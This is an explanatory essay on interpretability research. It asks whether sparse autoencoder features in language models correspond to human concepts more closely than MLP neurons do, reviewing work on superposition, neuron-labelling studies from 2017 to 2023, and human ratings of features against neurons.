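# Are sparse autoencoder features closer to human concepts than neurons are?

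## What neurons, features and concepts are, and what the claim says

A language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that training sets automatically, so nobody wrote down what each one is for. Interpretability researchers try to work this out afterwards. They need a unit to study, meaning a part of the model that is small enough to examine on its own and ideally does something a person can describe.

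Neurons were the obvious candidates for units that match human concepts, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a report from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. The researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to re-express the model's activity in a larger set of units, which they called features. They argued that these features come much closer than neurons to having a single meaning each. Many readers concluded that features are closer to human concepts than neurons are. That may well be true, but the claim can mean several things, and good evidence for one of them can be poor evidence for another.

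### The MLP layer and its neurons

Current language models are mostly transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. For each token, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) that researchers call the residual stream. Each block contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which works on each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the residual stream. So after any block, the vector equals the token's starting vector plus everything the attention and MLP layers have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

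An MLP layer stretches the vector x that it receives into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the result back to the original length. The entries of the long middle vector are the neurons. In the baseline model of Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, the residual stream has 768 entries and the middle layer has 3,072. In this older design the activation of neuron i, meaning the number it outputs on a given token, is

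aᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a learned vector of weights and bᵢ is a learned number. The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the products, which gives a large sum when x points in roughly the same direction as wᵢ. The function max(0, …), called ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero.

Most recent models use a gated version, with two weight vectors per neuron:

aᵢ = Swish(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

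Swish(z) stays close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large and positive, so the first factor works as a soft switch on the second. Shazeer found that gated layers predicted missing text somewhat better than ungated layers of the same size, but had no explanation for it. The Swish version is called SwiGLU, and the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families all adopted it (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026). Gating matters when interpreting neurons because it lets their activations go strongly negative. If the gate term is 3 and the other term is −2, the activation is about −5.7. A neuron "fires" when its activation is clearly away from zero, and a gated neuron can fire in either direction, possibly for different reasons.

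In both designs, the neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the product to the residual stream. This is why Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. To interpret a neuron, one can therefore examine both what makes it fire and what it adds when it does.

It also matters where in the model one measures. The nonlinearity acts on each entry of the middle layer separately, which makes those entries special directions for the computation. Researchers call this a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate its axes and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. The layer's compressed output lacks one too, yet Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse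 in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier comparisons with SAEs used the entries of that output as their "neurons". Properly, neurons are the entries of the middle layer, after the nonlinearity and before the compression.

### Why one neuron might mean several things

A space of 3,072 dimensions can hold at most 3,072 directions at right angles to one another. A language model plausibly has to keep track of many more properties of text than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that it does so by giving them overlapping directions. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) state two conditions for superposition. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder must still be able to recover the value of each property to a stated accuracy.

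Overlapping directions can still be readable when the properties they represent are rare. Suppose that "legal language" and "dialogue" each apply to 1 percent of tokens, independently of each other, and that a single neuron represents both. Its value is +1 for legal language, −1 for dialogue, and 0 when neither or both are present. A later layer can read legal language from the positive values and dialogue from the negative ones, and it is wrong only when both are present, on about one token in 10,000. Shi and colleagues analyze the general case. At this level of rarity, the nonlinear readout recovers about 99 percent of the variance of each property, whereas the best linear readout never recovers more than half.

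So two properties fit into one dimension, but the neuron then fires on both legal language and dialogue, which are unrelated. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a unit that responds to one kind of input monosemantic. In a real layer, the overlaps would be smaller and far more numerous, with each property's direction spread across many neurons and each neuron contributing to many properties.

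Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. If two properties lie on two neurons and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both properties, but the directions are still at right angles and do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues describe how the training objective can also produce polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive contexts, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training would favour the mixed neuron. Barez and colleagues accordingly list superposition among the field's unproven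 hypotheses, and Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now disputes that it was the right explanation even for well-known early examples.

The hypothesis nonetheless motivated the SAE. If a model stores properties along overlapping directions, a method that finds those directions should yield cleaner units than the neurons.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE takes a vector x of the model's activity at one place (the neurons of an MLP layer, say, or the residual stream) and passes it through an encoder and a decoder. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder computes the activation of every feature:

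f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

W is a learned matrix with one row per feature, and b and c are learned offsets. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from the features that came out above zero:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is a direction of length one that belongs to feature i, and the whole set of features is the SAE's dictionary. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

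‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The left part is the reconstruction error. The right part, the L1 penalty, grows with the total feature activation, which pushes the SAE to describe each token with few features. Fixing the length of the directions prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate, which would not make it any sparser. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

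For example, suppose the dictionary for a layer of two gated neurons consists of three directions that Shi and colleagues discuss, which lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same directions as its rows, and the offsets are zero. On some token, the neurons' values are x = (−1, 1.73).

Both neurons are firing, and neither value is informative by itself. The encoder takes the dot product of x with each row and gets −1, 2 and −1. ReLU turns these into f = (0, 2, 0), so only the second feature is active. The decoder computes 2 × (−0.5, 0.87), which gives (−1, 1.73) up to rounding, so the reconstruction error is zero. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2, which is also the total loss.

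The L1 penalty also tends to make an SAE underestimate how strongly its features are active, an effect called shrinkage. In the example, lowering the active feature from 2 to 1.95 raises the squared error to 0.0025 but reduces the penalty to 0.195, for a slightly better total of 0.1975. A popular alternative, the top-k SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest encoder outputs for each token, setting the rest to zero. With k = 1, it would keep the 2 in the example, and no penalty would favor a smaller value. In practice, k is commonly between 32 and 150, according to Barez and colleagues.

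The method relies on few features being present at once, and it works less well when several are. If d₁ and d₂ are both present at strength 2, the neurons read (1, 1.73) and the encoder returns (1, 1, 0), which identifies the right features but at half their strength. If all three are present equally, they cancel and the neurons read (0, 0), so no decoding method could distinguish this token from one with no features present.

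The SAE is trained to rebuild x from few parts, and nothing in its loss refers to human concepts. Researchers hope the parts will be meaningful because a single passage involves only a few of the many things text can be about. This is an assumption about how models organise their activity, and a dictionary can achieve a low loss even if the assumption is wrong.

Later work also uses transcoders, which have the same kind of sparse features as SAEs but are trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Their features therefore approximate the layer's computation, whereas an SAE's features describe a single vector.

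### What it would take to correspond to a concept

Researchers use "feature" in more than one way. Barez and colleagues apply it to any structure inside a model that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, which would make the claim about features true by definition. Below, "feature" means one learned unit of an SAE or a transcoder, whatever it responds to.

"Concept" is harder to define. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody specified in advance. They define a concept as a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have, identified in practice by a description in natural language. This definition is workable but very permissive. Their examples from existing dictionaries include the Byzantine Empire, economic inequality, "a person named Katie or Kathryn" and "something that ends in 'it'". All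 four count as concepts because a person can apply each description to a new text. Barez and colleagues go further and allow concepts for which humans have no words. Models may contain such concepts, but a unit tuned to one could hardly count as close to a human concept.

Even with the concept settled, there are at least four things that "this unit corresponds to it" could mean.

The easiest criterion to satisfy is that people can name what the unit fires on. Someone reads the passages with the highest activations, sees contracts and statutes, and writes down "legal language". This label is weak evidence about the passages the person did not read, because those with the highest activations may not be representative of the rest.

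A stricter requirement is that the description predicts when the unit will fire on new texts. Peng and colleagues outline the usual procedure. Researchers give a language model some texts on which the unit is strongly active and some on which it is not, and ask it for the concept that the active ones share. A language model then marks other texts for that concept, and the researchers measure how well the marks agree with the unit's real activations. This is a clear improvement because a description can fail the test. But the score depends on both the unit and the description, so a low score may come from a unit that matches no single concept or from a poor description of one that does.

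Another test is whether the unit fires on every instance of the concept and on nothing else. Suppose legal language makes up 1 percent of tokens and the unit fires on 0.2 percent of tokens, all of them legal. Anyone who inspects the unit will see only legal text and name it correctly, but it misses four fifths of the concept and would be a poor detector of legal language. People who complain about polysemantic neurons usually mean the opposite failure, in which a unit fires on the whole concept and on much else. To measure either failure, researchers must know beforehand where the concept occurs, so this test works only for concepts that someone has already labelled.

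The last requirement is that the model uses the unit for the concept. Researchers check this by intervening on the unit, for instance by switching it off or turning it up, and looking at what changes in the output. Bricken and colleagues ask that a feature's downstream effects agree with the interpretation of what activates it. Barez and colleagues combine this with the previous requirement when they describe an ideal neuron for the word "blue". It is strongly active whenever the word appears and close to zero otherwise, and changing its value moves the output towards or away from blue things. Shi and colleagues warn that the network may not use a feature that people can describe well in words.

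A unit can pass some of these tests and fail others. Likewise, features can do better than neurons on one test and the same or worse on another.

### Two questions inside the claim

The phrase "close to a human concept" is also ambiguous in all four tests. It may mean that a unit has one meaning rather than several, or that its meaning is abstract, like "legal language" rather than "the word *pursuant*". Much of the early argument for SAEs was about the number of meanings, but the phrase "human concepts" suggests abstract meanings.

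The two questions have independent answers. A detector of a single word is monosemantic but not abstract. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of the reverse, a neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 that responds strongly to pictures of lipstick and of wild boars. Each is a real category of object that no fixed arrangement of pixels defines, but together they don't form a coherent concept.

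| | Surface pattern | Abstract concept |
|---|---|---|
| One meaning | A feature for "something that ends in 'it'", from the examples of Peng and colleagues | A feature for the Byzantine Empire, from the same examples |
| Several unrelated meanings | The neuron of Bricken and colleagues for citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean | The image-model neuron for lipstick and wild boars |

The Byzantine feature belongs in its column because it fires on English, French and Spanish passages, including one about the "emperador romano de Oriente", which does not contain the word "Byzantine" or anything spelled like it. We can tell which of the two columns a unit belongs in by changing the words while keeping the meaning, and checking whether the unit still fires. We can also test the same word with different meanings. If a unit for "bank" fires on passages about both rivers and mortgages, it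 is responding to the spelling.

Placing the neuron from *Towards Monosemanticity* on the left is a judgement. Korean has its own script, HTTP requests begin with fixed strings, and citations and dialogue have distinctive punctuation, so surface cues would be enough to produce everything on the neuron's list. Only such tests could show whether the neuron relies on those cues.

The line between monosemantic and polysemantic units is also unclear. A unit that fires on "Monday", "March" and "1997" could be counted as having three meanings, or just one, which is dates. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, notes that whether a neuron counts as monosemantic can depend on what the researcher accepts as a single concept, and that responses that look unrelated may share a regularity. The same is true of features,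 so a fair comparison has to use the same standard for what counts as one concept in both.

Whether a unit seems to have one meaning can also depend on whether one looks at what activates it or at how it affects the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These subjects are unrelated, so judged by what activates it, the neuron belongs in the bottom right of the table. But the tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the answer "John", so it has a single meaning when judged by its effect on the output.

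## How neurons came to be seen as text-pattern detectors, 2017 to 2023

An early result encouraged the hope that each unit in a language model would stand for one concept. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, roughly the next character. The model was an LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running state, here of 4,096 numbers, or units. When the researchers used this state to sort reviews into positive and negative, they noticed that the classification depended almost entirely on one unit. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on that unit was right 92.30 percent of the time, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier that used the whole state.

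The unit also affected what the model wrote. With its value held at 1, the model generated mostly reviews from happy customers, and with its value held at −1, mostly complaints. The unit tracked a concept that people had labelled independently, although nobody had trained the model to recognise sentiment. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the result surprised the team, who believed it to be a general property of certain large networks trained to predict the next step of their input.

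Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that a classifier could do just as well without the sentiment unit. When they deleted the unit and retrained the classifier on the remaining ones, accuracy on a standard set of film-review sentences was 91.87 percent, compared with 91.76 percent when the unit was included. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most of these did better than the sentiment unit alone. Information about sentiment was evidently spread over many units, one of which was very easy to interpret.

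Donnelly and Roegiest also added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence. The accuracy of the classifier that used the whole state fell to 52 percent, little better than guessing. They did not run this test on the sentiment unit alone, but the result suggests that a state that seems to represent a review's mood can depend heavily on the last word. For transformers, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* later traced sentiment to a single direction in activation space, which need not match any single neuron.

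### Keys, values and the patterns that people found

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) did the most to establish the description of neurons as pattern detectors. For each neuron in a feed-forward layer, also called an MLP layer, the paper calls the input weights the neuron's key and the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream its value. The names come from a kind of memory that compares an input with a list of keys and returns the values paired with the keys that match. These names only redescribe the layer, but the paper also claims that each key matches a recognisable pattern in the text and that its value favours the tokens likely to come next.

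Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked 10 neurons at random from each layer, 160 in total, and computed each neuron's activation on every opening stretch of every sentence in the training data. "I love dogs" counts as three texts: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". A graduate student in language processing then read the 25 texts that activated each neuron most. The student wrote down any pattern that occurred in at least three of them and classified it as "shallow" (such as a repeated word or phrase) or "semantic" (such as a repeated topic).

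The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65 and 80 percent of the texts contained at least one of the patterns. The average neuron may not have three or four separate meanings, though, because its patterns can be related. Geva and colleagues printed all 25 texts for only one neuron, which is in layer 5. The student recorded two patterns for it, a shallow one for texts ending with the word "press" and a semantic one described as "press/news related". Twenty-one texts have the shallow pattern and four have the semantic one, but three of those four also end with "press".

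Some texts on the same list are about pressing a button in a video game, others are about journalists, and one is about a wrestling move called the Gorilla press. They have only the spelling "press" in common. The neuron therefore seems to detect a text pattern, responding almost exclusively to one word regardless of the concept it expresses.

Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, where a neuron's texts often shared their last word, such as "substitutes" for one neuron in layer 1. Semantic patterns became more prominent in layers 10 to 16. One neuron in layer 16 had texts about television shows with no obvious wording in common. Geva and colleagues also checked the trend without relying on the students' judgement. For 1,600 neurons, they removed the first, the last or a random token from each of the top 50 texts. Removing the last token changed the activation the most, but it mattered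 less in the upper layers, which is consistent with those neurons depending less on a particular final word.

The "semantic" category was loose, though, and included a layer-13 neuron for texts that break off in the middle of a time range, like "from 11:00 am to". This pattern is more general than a single word, but someone could probably write a fairly good detector for it that looks only for digits, colons and a few prepositions.

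The evidence about values was also strongest in the upper layers. The researchers compared the token each value favoured most with the token that actually followed the neuron's top text. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose to as much as 3.5 percent, which is low but far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance. In one of the clearest cases, a layer-15 neuron's value favours "part", and 92 percent of the neuron's top 50 texts continue with that word, as in "owing in large part".

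Even a correct description of one neuron gives little information about what its layer does. On a typical text, between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons were active. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top-ranked token differed from that of every neuron in it.

### The same unit on different texts

The students based all of their labels on the highest-activating texts in a single collection. Researchers already had reason to distrust such labels. In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) studied a unit that predicted the word "race" in a small model trained on image captions. The caption that activated the unit most was about horse racing. When they used an algorithm to assemble the words that activated it most, motorcycles also appeared.

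Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the method could be badly misleading. BERT is an older Google model that turns a sentence into vectors. They took the final 768-entry vector summarising each sentence and looked for the sentences with the highest value on a given entry. For entry 221, the top questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, such as "On 16 June 2006", and those from a collection of novels described someone taking an object out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have found a convincing label and had no reason to doubt it.

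The researchers then tested this more systematically. Pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top results or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 entries, but for only 14 percent of the random sets, so they were not just imagining the patterns. However, the patterns differed between collections, with an average of 2.5 different patterns per entry. When the researchers replaced the entries with random directions in the 768-dimensional space, both annotators found a pattern in 82 percent of cases, about the same rate as for the entries, though there was no reason to expect these directions to be meaningful.

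Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed much of this to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on similar topics lie close together, so the ones furthest out in almost any direction tend to be neighbours and to share a topic. Sentences from another collection occupy a different region of the space, so a different group of neighbours is furthest out in the same direction. The sentences furthest out in a direction can therefore have a clear theme even if the direction represents nothing.

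The result is often relevant to neurons, but the 768 entries it concerns are not neurons in the sense used here. They belong to a vector with no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect each entry to have its own meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues established that top examples from one collection of texts are poor evidence for a label. This also applies to the labels of Geva and colleagues, because all their texts came from Wikipedia.

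### Starting from a concept and looking for its neurons

One can avoid part of this problem by working in the opposite direction. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, began with properties of text that they could label, such as "is in French", and searched for the neurons that best predicted them. Their method is called sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations, and a k-sparse probe may use at most k neurons:

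score = c + β₁a₁ + … + βₖaₖ

The activations a₁ to aₖ come from the chosen neurons, and training sets the weights β and the offset c. The probe predicts that the property is present if the score is high enough. With k = 1, the probe finds the best single neuron for the property. If one neuron does badly but five do well together, the model may represent the property across several neurons.

Trying every possible set of neurons would take too long, so the researchers first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the property. They then trained a probe on these neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights, and repeated both steps until only k remained. For small k, they could also use an exact optimisation method guaranteed to find the best set among the neurons that passed the first filter.

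They scored each probe on new examples with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The unit in the earlier example, which fires on one fifth of all legal language and on nothing else, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so its F1 score is only 0.33. A neuron that fires on all legal language and on much other text has perfect recall but low precision, so it also scores poorly.

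The score depends on which examples the probe has to tell apart. If the positive examples are names of politicians and the negative ones are random words, a neuron that fires on all names of people will look like a politician neuron, because random words rarely include other people's names. Gurnee and colleagues therefore treated a high score as a reason to examine a neuron more closely, on much more text. They studied more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Unlike Bolukbasi and colleagues, they measured actual MLP neurons.

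Researchers looked in early layers for neurons that detect compound words such as "social security" or "prime factors". The probe had to distinguish "social security" from phrases that contain only one of the two words, and many single neurons did this almost perfectly. Each phrase therefore seemed to have its own neuron, but on a wider range of text the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". If the researchers had judged this neuron by its 20 strongest activations in 10 billion tokens, they would have formed a different impression, because 16 of those are inside German words beginning with "Schönhe".

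Several such neurons can still identify a phrase together. Suppose three neurons each output 1 on "social security", and each also outputs up to 2 on its own list of unrelated phrases. If no other phrase is on more than one list, their outputs add up to 3 for "social security" and to at most 2 for anything else. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer whose summed activation separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed, even though some other phrases activated the individual neurons more strongly.

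Phrases are particularly well suited to sharing neurons. In the example of legal language and dialogue sharing one neuron, a later layer made errors only when both were present. Bigrams can't cause that kind of error, because two different bigrams can never end at the same token. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens also allows 2.5 billion bigrams, far too many for each to have its own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues regarded this sharing as the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. Alternatively, the model could store no more properties than it has neurons, but along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. They argued against this partly by showing that the best single neurons predicted compound words better than the best random directions did. If individual neurons had no special role, there should be no such difference.

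In the middle layers, by contrast, the researchers found single neurons that respond to the context of a whole passage, for example that it is in French, comes from a US patent, or is code in the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron in layer 6 of the 1-billion-parameter model fires on it only in Go code, unlike the "press" neuron, which fires on the same word whatever the context. Setting a French neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting French text and left its predictions for other text almost unchanged. In the 70-million-parameter model, this raised the average loss on French passages by 8 percent, but in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one neuron raised it by only 0.2 percent.

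These neurons seemed to have one meaning each, but Gurnee and colleagues were careful not to claim they had proved it. The French neuron also fires on French names in text that is not French. Many of the code neurons do not fire inside comments, where programmers write ordinary sentences. A neuron might also respond to something so rare that samples hardly ever include it. A label can be wrong even when the probe does well. For example, one neuron seemed to detect the names of ice hockey players but appeared, on a wider look, to be about Canada.

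### Counting the tokens behind each neuron

Sparse probing finds good examples, but it can't show how common they are. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) took a more exhaustive approach to OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero and researchers don't need to choose a threshold for firing.

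The researchers recorded which tokens each neuron fired on, then counted the fewest tokens that together account for at least 95 percent of its firings. For example, a neuron might fire 1,000 times: 600 times on "title", 250 on "Title", 110 on "titles" and 40 on other words. The first three tokens account for 960 firings, so the neuron's count is three. The researchers did the same for bigrams and trigrams.

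A neuron with a low count may still not be a detector, because it might fire on "title" only occasionally, when the context is right. Voita and colleagues therefore applied a stricter test to neurons with a count of five or less. They kept only the tokens on which the neuron fired at least 95 percent of the time, and required that these tokens account for at least 95 percent of its firings. A neuron that passes fires on its tokens almost regardless of the preceding text. The largest model had 5,351 of these token detectors, a small fraction of its neurons, since each layer has more than 35,000.

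Most detectors covered several forms of one word. One responded to "weather" with or without a capital letter, and another to "school", "schools" and "schooling". The vectors they added to the residual stream partly fit the key-value account. The "weather" neuron, for instance, promoted "patterns" and "conditions". But it also suppressed "weather" itself, and more than 80 percent of token detectors likewise suppressed their own triggers. The researchers suggested that the model removes information about the current word as it moves on to predicting the next one.

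Larger models had more token detectors, and a smaller set of tokens accounted for a neuron's firings. They also had more "dead" neurons, which never fired in a sample of over 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70 percent of neurons were dead, although some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. Detectors in different layers mostly covered different tokens, so the largest model had detectors for no more than about 1,500 tokens in any one layer but for over 10,000 in total.

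All the dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and the counts of tokens and n-grams also cover only that half. Voita and colleagues also found neurons that fit neither the "text pattern" nor the "concept" description because they fire according to a token's position, whatever the text is about. Ten of them in the second layer of the smallest model divide up all the possible positions. Because of such neurons, the researchers doubted that the key-value account could describe MLP layers completely.

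### Early layers, later layers and older models

The studies agree that many neurons in early layers respond to particular words and phrases, but disagree about how many each neuron responds to. Gurnee and colleagues found early neurons that fire on long lists of unrelated phrases, and inferred that these layers rely on superposition more than the others do. Voita and colleagues found early neurons that respond to a single word, and argued that there are few enough surface patterns for a large model to dedicate neurons to them. Both may be right, since there are far fewer single tokens than phrases, and the largest OPT model Voita studied is almost ten times the size of the largest Pythia model Gurnee studied. Evidence that neurons detect surface patterns therefore did not always come with evidence that they are polysemantic.

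The work suggested that later layers respond to more abstract meanings. Geva and colleagues found mostly semantic patterns in the upper layers, and Gurnee and colleagues' best candidates for neurons with a single meaning were context neurons in the middle layers. I would not rely much on any precise version of this claim, because the first result comes from students reading top examples and the second from a selection of neurons that scored well.

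 Nobody had yet measured what share of later neurons respond to an abstract concept.

These results also come from older models. None of the transformers studied has the gated layers that most recent models use, and the method of Voita and colleagues depends on ReLU's exact zeros. A gated neuron rarely outputs exactly zero and can fire in two directions, so the same count would require a threshold and a separate tally for each direction. Even small design choices can affect the results. The 350-million-parameter OPT model, which normalises its vectors at a different point from the rest of the family, had no dead neurons, and its neurons did not specialise in a few n-grams as those in the other models did. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, had already found that replacing the activation function substantially raised the share of MLP neurons that people could interpret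 in blinded tests.

The key-value description outlasted these models and still appears in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison (2023) noted that by May 2023 OpenAI was using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of its much older GPT-2. This made it possible to label far more neurons than students could by hand. In 2026, researchers returned to studying neurons, this time in newer, gated models, including the Llama neuron that promotes the answer "John".

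## People rate features against neurons, 2023 and 2024

In the early studies of neurons, a graduate student could find three or four patterns for each neuron, but the studies did not test whether some other unit of the same model would have been easier to describe. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues had one person score neurons and SAE features from the same layer on the same scale, without knowing which were which, and the features scored far higher.

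### One rater and a scale from 0 to 14

The model was a one-block transformer whose MLP layer had 512 neurons. The researchers trained many dictionaries on this layer and concentrated on one with 4,096 features. Before the rating, they excluded about one feature in nine, made up of 168 that never fired in 100 million examples and 292 that fired on fewer than one example in a million. This raised the features' scores, because hardly any of the very rare features were interpretable, but it seems fair, since such features play almost no part in processing ordinary text.

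Adam Jermyn, one of the report's authors, rated the units using a rubric he had written with his co-author Nick Turner. For each unit, he looked at the text on which it fired and the next tokens it made more likely. He then settled on an interpretation and gave points as follows.

| What the rater judged | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0 to 3 |
| How well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0 to 5 |
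| How well the tokens that the unit promotes fit it | 0 to 3 |
| If some promoted tokens do not fit, whether their effect sizes are clearly separate from the rest | 0 or 1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0 to 3 |

The maximum is 14, not 15, because the one-point item applies only when some promoted tokens do not fit.

Geva and colleagues had shown their students only the texts that activated each neuron most. Bricken and colleagues wanted to avoid this, because a polysemantic neuron can look monosemantic at the top of its range. They divided the range from zero to each unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them. Jermyn scored intervals separately, using his interpretation of the whole unit. He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, or about two and a half per unit.

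The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12. The researchers considered features scoring above 8 quite interpretable, though they called this threshold very subjective. Intervals with stronger activations fit the interpretations better than those with weaker ones.

A gap between 0 and 12 is too large to be explained by a small sample. It is less clear how much of it depends on the rater. Jermyn did not see the labels, but a page that mixes citations, HTTP requests and Korean strongly suggests that the unit is a neuron, and he was rating his own team's method. A second rater would have shown whether other people agreed with him. Random sets of texts, like those Bolukbasi and colleagues mixed in, would have shown how often he found a pattern where there was none.

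The sampling also favours strong activations, even though it was meant to look beyond them. Suppose a feature with a maximum activation of 11 fires 1,000 times, 900 of them below 1. The lowest interval then holds 90 percent of the firings but supplies only one eleventh of the examples. A feature could score well on most of its intervals even if most of its firings did not fit the interpretation. Bricken and colleagues gave strong activations this much weight because they change the model's predictions more. The scores are therefore better evidence of what a feature does when it affects predictions most than of what it typically does.

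### What the points reward

The rubric gives points for having a single, specific meaning, but not for being abstract. For example, a feature might fire only on the word "the" in mathematical writing and promote mathematical nouns. (The dictionaries do contain a feature for "the" in mathematics.) A rater could be fully confident in an interpretation of this feature, find that every token fits, and call the interpretation very specific, for a perfect 14. A feature for regret, which people express in countless ways, might get 2 points for confidence, 4 for the activating tokens, 1 for the promoted tokens and 2 for specificity, for a total of 9. Yet most people would call regret the better example of a human concept.

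The rubric also penalises neurons with more than one clear meaning, because it scores each unit on a single interpretation. A neuron that responds to exactly two easily recognised things may score as badly as one that responds to nothing in particular. This is reasonable for measuring monosemanticity, but people may still have been able to say something true about the typical neuron, even though the median score was 0.

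*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that researchers use "monosemanticity" for several different properties, such as firing on a coherent set of inputs, having a short description and playing a single causal role. The 14-point scale adds several of these together. A unit that got full marks for confidence, activating tokens and specificity but none for its effects on the output would score 11, well above the threshold of 8.

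### Raters from outside the team

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked other people to do the rating. They used Pythia-70M, a six-layer model and the smallest of the Pythia models that Gurnee and colleagues had searched for neurons. For each unit, the raters saw the tokens that activated it most, the tokens whose probability changed most when the researchers switched it off, and example texts shaded according to its activation. The raters wrote a description of the unit and rated its interpretability from 0 to 100.

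Some units were random, and others were the 30 with the largest estimated effect on a particular task. One task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject across an intervening clause. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" should be followed by "does", not "do". The other task was to identify people's professions from their biographies. The mean ratings were as follows.

| Units | Neurons | Features |
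|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Largest effect on verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Largest effect on identifying professions | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The features scored higher than the neurons in every row, which makes it less likely that Jermyn's scores merely reflected his own taste. But the gap between random features and random neurons is much smaller than in his ratings, and random features scored only slightly above the middle of the scale. The score of 81.5 is for features that mattered for one task, and probably few features picked at random from a dictionary would be like them.

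Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any axis of the model's activation space, even if no nonlinearity comes before it. They trained their SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of attention and MLP layers, none of which has a privileged basis. Bricken and colleagues used activations taken after the ReLU, so their smaller study is the fairer test of neurons.

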